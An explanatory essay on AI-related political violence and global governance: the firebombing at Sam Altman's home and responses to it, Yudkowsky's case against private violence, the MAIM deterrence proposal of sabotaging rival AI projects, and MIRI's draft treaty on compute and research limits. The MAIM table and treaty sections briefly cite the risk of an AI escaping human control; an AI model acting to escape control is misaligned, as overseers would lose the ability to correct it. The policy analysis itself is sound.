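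Investigators say he had kerosene, a lighter and a document about AI. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes parts of the document that appear in the federal complaint. The writer refers to "our impending extinction" and says that if he is going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". Prosecutors say he also carried the names and addresses of AI executives.

Moreno-Gama had published six long essays online between January and March. In one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", he compared the arrival of advanced AI to stronger civilizations conquering weaker ones, and blamed "a few insecure men at the top". He also praised two figures he called the Warrior and the Martyr, and wrote that the Warrior is willing to kill for his ideas as well as die for them. He had also joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In December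 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered destructive device. Federal prosecutor Craig Missakian says he will treat the case as domestic terrorism, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. Public defender Diamond Ward calls it "a property crime, at best" in KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. The defense team says Moreno-Gama is on the autism spectrum and was in crisis at the time.

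He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and that they thought she might have helped him. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment in place of prosecution, but Ward was not seeking it at that point.

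### How the AI safety movement responded

PauseAI condemned the attack and said that Altman and his family deserved to be safe. It said that Moreno-Gama had joined its server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other role in the group. PauseAI banned his account after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped after realizing investigators might need them. PauseAI also argued that peaceful protest groups reduce the danger, because people with serious fears and no outlet for them are more likely to act alone.

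A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* wrote that they had heard that PauseAI and Stop AI, another protest group, both explicitly rejected Moreno-Gama's open interest in violence. PauseAI's own account is milder. It says its moderators found one of his messages ambiguous and gave him a warning.

The most detailed response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and thinks AI will probably kill everyone. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he condemns all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law. He says political violence doesn't work and would be immoral even if it did.

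Mowshowitz thinks nearly all prominent people who warn about extinction have handled the subject of violence well. But he wants a few of them to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe it is accurate, and to stop saying that AI companies brought the violence on themselves. He does not claim to know whether such language influenced the suspect. PauseAI's rhetoric may have affected him, or he may have joined the server because he already held extreme views.

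Threats and encouragement also came from outside the movement. Mowshowitz was most frightened by Instagram comments in which members of the general public cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, reported that an investor had called for violence against him. Altman at first connected the attack to a critical magazine profile that he had called "incendiary", then took the word back. He asked people to calm their rhetoric but also wrote that fear of AI was justified.

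### Predictable force and pointless violence

Yudkowsky responded to the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which makes two arguments against private violence. One is that people can foresee and avoid the force behind a law. He starts from a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that taxes ultimately depend on a gun, since someone who refuses to pay, refuses the fine and then escapes from jail may be shot. Yudkowsky accepts this but says it matters that people can avoid the gun by paying their taxes. He argues that in a well-run country, force comes from a short list of authorities whose rules anyone can learn. When private individuals use force, nobody can know who might attack them or what would keep them safe.

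Yudkowsky does not claim that predictable force is always just. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest may suffer under a terrible law, but he can avoid attack by obeying it. Yudkowsky wants Altman, like everyone else, to be forbidden to build a superintelligence and to have nothing to fear if he obeys.

Yudkowsky also argues that private violence could not stop AI. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut down his laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips instead. Anything one researcher knows, others could discover a few months later. Closing one coal-fired power plant reduces emissions a little, but he argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would save no one and would only slightly delay everyone's death. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a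 child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

He adds that violence damages the cause, because movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. He notes that some people who want faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent, and says they would be unlikely to do that if they thought violence would slow AI down.

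The evidence on protest is less settled than he suggests. One commenter who had reviewed the research was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones do not, but gave only a 40 percent chance that violent protests backfire. Another objected that successful violent movements often hide or excuse their violence, so historians may undercount them.

Another reader thought the comparison with puppies would not persuade the people who most needed persuading. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman does influence AI development, and an attacker might believe that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replacement answers this objection better than the comparison does. But arguing that violence is futile still leaves open what someone who thinks it would work should do. Mowshowitz addresses this by saying that violence would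 be wrong even if it worked. He explains that people focus on its futility because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral.

### Readers who reject the distinction

Some critics go further and call any harsh criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack more likely without telling any particular person to carry one out. They do not need to show that Yudkowsky wants violence, and can grant that he carefully distinguishes between laws and attacks. They can still reply that some readers will remember only the claims that everyone is about to die and that particular people are responsible.

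A few readers have rejected the distinction. In a comment on his 2023 clarification, one wrote that violence may be rational for someone who expects AI to improve very suddenly and thinks doom is likely. Another, commenting on the 2026 essay, agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it, citing the English Parliament, which fought King Charles I in the name of laws he had broken. This commenter added that nobody should expect, or even hope, that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

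Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force not always wrong, and that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt. So his distinction between lawful and unlawful force does not rule out every act of private violence in history. His argument against violence toward AI companies rests mainly on his claim that it would fail.

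He replies that a movement's leaders have a duty to ask their followers to be peaceful, and that they do so, but that they cannot succeed every time because any large population includes some people who are mentally ill. If the possibility of one violent listener were enough to silence a warning, nobody could discuss any serious danger. He also points out that a belief does not become false because someone could use it to justify violence.

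Moreno-Gama's case does not settle the dispute. His lawyer blames psychosis and prosecutors blame his views on AI, but both may have contributed. In the parts of his writings that have been made public, he discusses extinction and the men he held responsible, not treaties or airstrikes, so he probably would have acted the same way if Yudkowsky had left the airstrikes out of his article. The warning about extinction is a more plausible influence, but hundreds of scientists have endorsed it and could not withdraw it without hiding what they believe.

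Mowshowitz's advice to change the language but keep the warning is more practical. The movement would lose little by following it, and it might make some difference to a reader who is looking for someone to blame. Even so, he expects it to become harder to convey how serious the danger is without encouraging some people to attack.

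## Sabotage and strikes between rival states

Yudkowsky wanted governments to close their own large data centers before threatening anyone else's. Other writers think states may attack rival AI projects even without a ban to enforce, because they fear what a rival would do with a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning that fear into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

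### Why a state would attack a rival's project

If one state built a superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals would have a reason to interfere whether or not it kept control of the AI. If it kept control, its AI scientists might design weapons that no other country could match, perhaps including a way to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. If it lost control, the AI would endanger every country. Promises would not reassure the rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the AI was for peaceful use.

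A lead of a few months would not normally give a country such power, but the paper warns that it could during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If a country is six months ahead and its automated researchers work ten times as fast as people, it will make five years' worth of progress before its rival can start its own recursion. Rivals would therefore want to stop the recursion early.

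Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a superintelligence would give one country a large enough lead to dominate the world. They note that China has stayed about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal American models, and that countries could protect enough of their nuclear weapons to keep deterring an attack. But for MAIM, what a frightened government believes matters more than whether such domination is likely.

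### From espionage to missiles

MAIM has an escalation ladder, a series of steps from the least to the most aggressive. States begin by spying on each other's projects. They can then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government that starts with mild measures gives its rival a chance to back down and can find out whether those measures are enough.

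Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets now. Data centers cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

The authors do not expect deterrence to remain stable by itself. They want states to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want states to build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to let rivals verify what the data centers are doing. Finally, they want states to avoid protecting their projects so well that rivals can no longer sabotage them.

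This last condition is unusual, because governments normally try to protect valuable technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. But a project that a foreign intelligence service can sabotage may also be vulnerable to criminals or terrorists. Governments would need security strong enough to stop small groups but weak enough to let a major power through, and it is hard to see how they could keep it at that level as attackers improved.

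Hendrycks and his coauthors reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and no state would trust its rivals to stop. They expect states to threaten each other first and cooperate later. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

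The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked first, so neither has anything to gain by starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and find that MAIM lacks most of them.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for normal activity | Gradual progress, with no obvious point at which to respond |
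| Visibility | Defenders can see missiles coming in time to react | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge how capable an AI is |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Unknown, because nobody knows what advanced AI attacks could do |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
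| Control of the technology | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | An AI might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have accepted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes an AI project. The state therefore does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and sabotage can discourage the rival from pursuing the project even if nobody knows who carried it out.

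That removes two of the seven differences, attribution and survival, and makes two others more serious. A state that retaliates already knows that an attack has happened, but one that acts in advance must correctly judge what its rival is about to achieve and succeed in preventing it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents MAIM to general readers, blurs the distinction between retaliating and acting in advance by saying that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation".

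### Whether a rival could see the trigger

Jason Ross Arnold examines the first of these problems in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which needed far less money and hardware than competing American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. The United States could also wrongly see a threat if, for example, China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistook this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotaged it.

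High stakes make false alarms more likely. Suppose an attack would certainly stop a rival's project. Attacking then looks worthwhile to a government if the probability that the project would lead to dominance, multiplied by the loss the government expects from that dominance, is greater than the loss it expects from attacking, including from retaliation. A government that expects to lose ten times as much from the rival's dominance as from attacking would attack at any probability above 10 percent. Near that threshold, about nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would not have led to dominance. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold would rise to 20 percent.

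Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond. He also thinks a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack, since AI already helps researchers write code and will gradually do more of their work. Inspections would help, and the original paper suggests states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state could not credibly threaten sabotage over a line it needed inspections to see.

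Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. States could begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for a response. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

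The example shows that a vague threat can deter, but everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid. An intelligence recursion would happen inside a company's computers, where rival states might not detect it. Vagueness about the response weakens deterrence less than uncertainty about whether the forbidden act has taken place, and only that uncertainty is specific to AI.

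### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined country. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. The best-known case of sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that had damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Abecassis says it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also seen war games about AI in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped. These games are weak evidence because their results partly reflect what the organizers assumed about sabotage.

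If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter anyone from starting one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival wrecks, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. To deter that country, the rival would have to threaten something beyond the program. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. He considers punishment much more dangerous because it means attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI.

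Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even when it does not stop a project. A country that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research. If it refuses to negotiate and starts to fortify its data centers, other countries learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider stronger measures. This is a sensible account of how to slow a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that the milder steps may fail, and that the system would then depend on threats of war.

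### Whether threats invite a first strike

Arnold worries that if American leaders believed China was about to attack their data centers, they might attack China's first. Chinese leaders could foresee this and would have the same reason to act quickly. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target of sabotage could deter it by threatening to retaliate. A 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might decide that American dominance was less frightening than the risk of nuclear war.

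Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they blame these problems on the race to build superintelligence. They argue that governments would have the same motives if nobody had written about MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular talks would at least reduce misunderstandings. This argument supports talks and transparency better than it supports threats, since a government could adopt the first two without threatening to attack anyone.

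In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates probabilities for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, MAIM is about two-thirds as likely to produce a dangerous confrontation as it is to produce restraint.

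Two of the RAND critics have proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. It suits a country that mainly fears attack, but if a country fears its rival's superintelligence, the rival's resilience would remove the last peaceful means of stopping it.

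### The Stokes report

The possibility of American attacks on Chinese data centers reached the general press in August 2026 through CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former Obama administration official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting that anyone will build it. He asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China in four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it.

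The options for a country that is behind include diplomacy, espionage, sabotage and physical attack. Stokes writes that it could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He lists missiles and bombs last, and calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to cause escalation.

His nine recommendations do not include bombing. The closest is that the government hold an exercise to work through how, and at what point, it might act to keep China from getting AGI. He also recommends that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and that it hold talks with China about AI. He notes that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for such talks. At an online event after publication, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence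 they would need to justify an attack.

The technology site TechRadar covered the report under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presenting as Stokes's advice an option he calls the most dangerous. It also wrote that the report suggests AGI is inevitable, although Stokes expressly declines to judge whether it will arrive. The exercise he actually recommends is still a serious step, because governments begin planning attacks with exercises of this kind.

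Stokes gives less reason for an attack than the MAIM paper does. He argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If so, its rival would have more time to catch up and less cause for panic. He also makes recommendations for only one country. TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers. Under MAIM it would be, since the system depends on each country being able to stop the other.

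### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. The ban on threats matters for MAIM, which is supposed to work without anyone attacking. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be.

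The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force when it finds a threat to international peace. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it would almost certainly never authorize an attack on an American or Chinese project. The other exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

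Some governments and lawyers think a state may also defend itself against an attack that has not yet begun. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others read Article 51 literally and reject any right to act before an attack begins. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration claimed a much wider right to act against dangers that were still developing. Two years later a United Nations panel accepted action against an imminent attack but said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

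Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, but this is a prediction about future law. MAIM is hard to justify under Webster's test, which allows force in self-defense only when a state has no time to deliberate and no choice of means. MAIM can work only if a recursion takes long enough for rivals to notice and respond, and a state with months to respond has both.

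The lower steps are easier to defend legally. International law has no general prohibition on spying. A cyberattack that destroys equipment probably counts as a use of force, but lawyers disagree about one that only corrupts data. A government could therefore act for some time without clearly breaking the law, but the steps most likely to stop a large project are clearly illegal.

### Osirak, Iran and the Gulf

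States have already used force to stop rivals from acquiring a dangerous technology. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and claimed self-defense. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then pursued a larger secret program. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria was more successful, as Syria did not retaliate and never rebuilt the facility.

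In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. American bombers then struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. In a leaked early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer verify what had become of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

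Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison also supports MAIM's critics. The strikes delayed the program, though by how much is disputed, and left outsiders knowing less about it, while MAIM depends on them knowing more. The fighting stayed limited, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States has thousands and China has hundreds.

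Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf in 2026. According to TechRadar, its missiles hit facilities of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, and knocked some American military capabilities offline. TechRadar calls this fairly effective. The attacks show that a state at war will target commercial data centers, and that they are hard to protect from missiles. They are weaker evidence about whether a strike would slow AI development, because interrupting a service that runs on a data center is much easier than ending an AI project, whose owners can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and train on other machines.

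### A balance of power instead of a ban

MAIM and Yudkowsky's plan could both lead to a missile strike on a data center, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky wants a ban that applies to everyone, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty with a similar aim. MAIM requires no treaty, and a state may keep developing AI as long as its rivals do not fear that it is about to dominate them.

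The difference is clearest when one country steals another's model. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A supporter of a ban would consider it a disaster, because two governments would then have a dangerous system. Likewise, if the United States and China approached superintelligence at the same speed, neither would have to fear domination by the other. Both would still have to fear losing control of AI, but each would find it hard to object to a risk it was also taking.

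MAIM also leaves most countries without a say. The United States, China and perhaps Russia could threaten each other's projects, but countries such as Brazil or Indonesia could neither stop a recursion nor prevent a war over one. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that even a leading country's allies would have good reason to fear that it could lose control of a superintelligence. Those allies would have to rely on the leading country's rivals to stop its project.

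## Treaties for a compulsory worldwide halt

MAIM leaves each government to decide when a rival's project has become intolerable. A treaty could set the limit in advance and apply it to every country. Scher and colleagues, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

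The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The drafters admit that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement now. They offer the text as a goal and describe smaller steps toward it, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

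### The limits on training

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a training run will produce one, so the working rules limit the number of operations a developer may use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
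- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The draft treaty would not recall models trained before the agreement, because anyone can already download many of them. It would, however, forbid training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

Companies were already training models with more computation than the top limit allows. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will let later models do more with the same number of operations. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

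A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show inspectors all the code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to house them in a declared facility. Private owners would still own their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

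Each country would have 120 days to register and gather its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

Inside the facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat some of the computations to check that the owner had described them truthfully. They could also have the chips connected with slow cables, which would prevent training but allow ordinary use, because chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

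Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory, which is practical because few firms make the most advanced ones. However, the main manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The Executive Council could also cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

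The largest data centers would be easy to find. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. An appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the draft treaty sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. The drafters also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records would be little help in finding them.

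The drafters estimate that a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete an illegal training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. But with the algorithms of 2025, the resulting model would be weaker than the best ones available. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same cluster more than three years. The agreement therefore has a considerable margin for error, provided that algorithms do not improve much.

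### Why the limits would have to keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, reaching the same ability after five years would take 1/3⁵, or 1/243, of the original compute. If the factor were six, it would take 1/6⁵, or 1/7,776.

A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years at the slower rate. That is below 10²², so a developer could train it without telling anybody. The number of operations needed would fall below 10²² after about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. The table gives the time needed to train such a model, using the drafters' assumptions about chip speed.

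| Number of H100s | Today | After five years, improving 3 times a year | After five years, improving 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 hours | 22 minutes |
| 16 | 2 years | 3 days | 2.3 hours |
| 1 | 32 years | 48 days | 1.5 days |

To keep the same control over what people could train, the technical body would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips just as fast. After five years at the slower rate, the limit would have fallen from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one H100, which is less powerful than a good gaming computer. At the faster rate, it would have fallen to about one five-hundredth of an H100, which a recent phone can match.

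The arithmetic exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a phone has far too little memory to train a large model. But it does show that rules that at first affected chip makers, data centers and the few people with half a million dollars' worth of hardware would eventually affect anyone with a computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer machines and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. A halt that depended on such monitoring would need something close to Bostrom's surveillance system.

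### Banning research instead of watching everyone

To stop algorithms from improving, the agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on training spread across many small sites. It would also restrict research on making AI chips more efficient or easier to manufacture. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, but nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited outright. Applied research, for example on drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

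To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The companies that make AI hardware employ about a million people, so the drafters suggest monitoring those firms rather than each employee. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

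A halt lasting decades would need a very effective ban. If the ban slowed efficiency gains from a factor of 3 a year to 1.2, efficiency would still rise a hundredfold in about 25 years. One good idea could also use up much of the margin. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

One objection to restricting research is that it threatens free inquiry. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but say they see no other way to make the halt work. As a precedent they cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen worked it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine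 *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the case was dropped by the government.

Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the rules by printing its source code as a book. AI research resembles encryption more than bomb-making, because thousands of people already know the methods and can develop new ones without rare materials. As the drafters say, though, most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and a ban would still slow research a great deal by taking away funding, colleagues and computers.

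The technical body would draw the line between general and applied work, and how much freedom researchers lost would depend on its decision. In an emergency, its director could move the line immediately for thirty days without the council's approval. Researchers could ask for a change, but the draft gives them no independent tribunal, so they would have to rely on their own country's courts.

The ban might also delay the research that is supposed to end the halt. One critic of the draft considers it a major fault that the agreement would substantially slow practical safety work. The technical body could allow safety evaluations, but researchers would mostly study older and weaker systems. This matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who put their hopes in smarter humans.

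### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If just the United States and China stopped, they think the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want every country in the agreement and expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly all of them.

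A country that refused to join could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in nearly all recent phones and computers. It could still rent monitored computing power from abroad. MIRI's *Summary* says that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Those measures begin with sanctions and can escalate, as a last resort, to cyberattacks and military strikes.

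Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to hand over their large clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. After leaving, they would face the same measures as any other non-member. The drafters have North Korea in mind, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. The right to leave would be of little use to a small country. The United States and China could leave more easily, because nobody else could force them to give up their chips.

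### The book and the call in *Persuasion*

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with less detail and a lower limit. They suggest that monitoring could begin when someone has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Eight would cost about $240,000. Owners could keep chips above the limit, but an international authority would have to be able to check that nobody was using them to bring superintelligence closer. Some readers have misread this as a ban on owning nine chips.

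MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the book, stresses that its proposals are first drafts and that its authors are not experts in international law. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, closely resembles the November text. Its notes say that gathering chips into declared sites would make them easier to "destroy" if a member kept breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues write "disable". In either case, a country that complied would make its data centers easier to attack, so it would need to be very confident that the other members would honor the treaty.

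Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a treaty in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. In the article, he asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement based on "trust but verify". Member countries would monitor data centers by satellite and press non-members through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He does not mention airstrikes, give any thresholds or propose a ban on research in the article.

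That makes Miotti's plan easier to support, but he himself warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Without limits on research, his treaty might stop working soon after governments signed it.

He answers doubts about feasibility with the nuclear precedent that Yudkowsky also uses, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The same reply applies, because several countries built the bomb anyway and even one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

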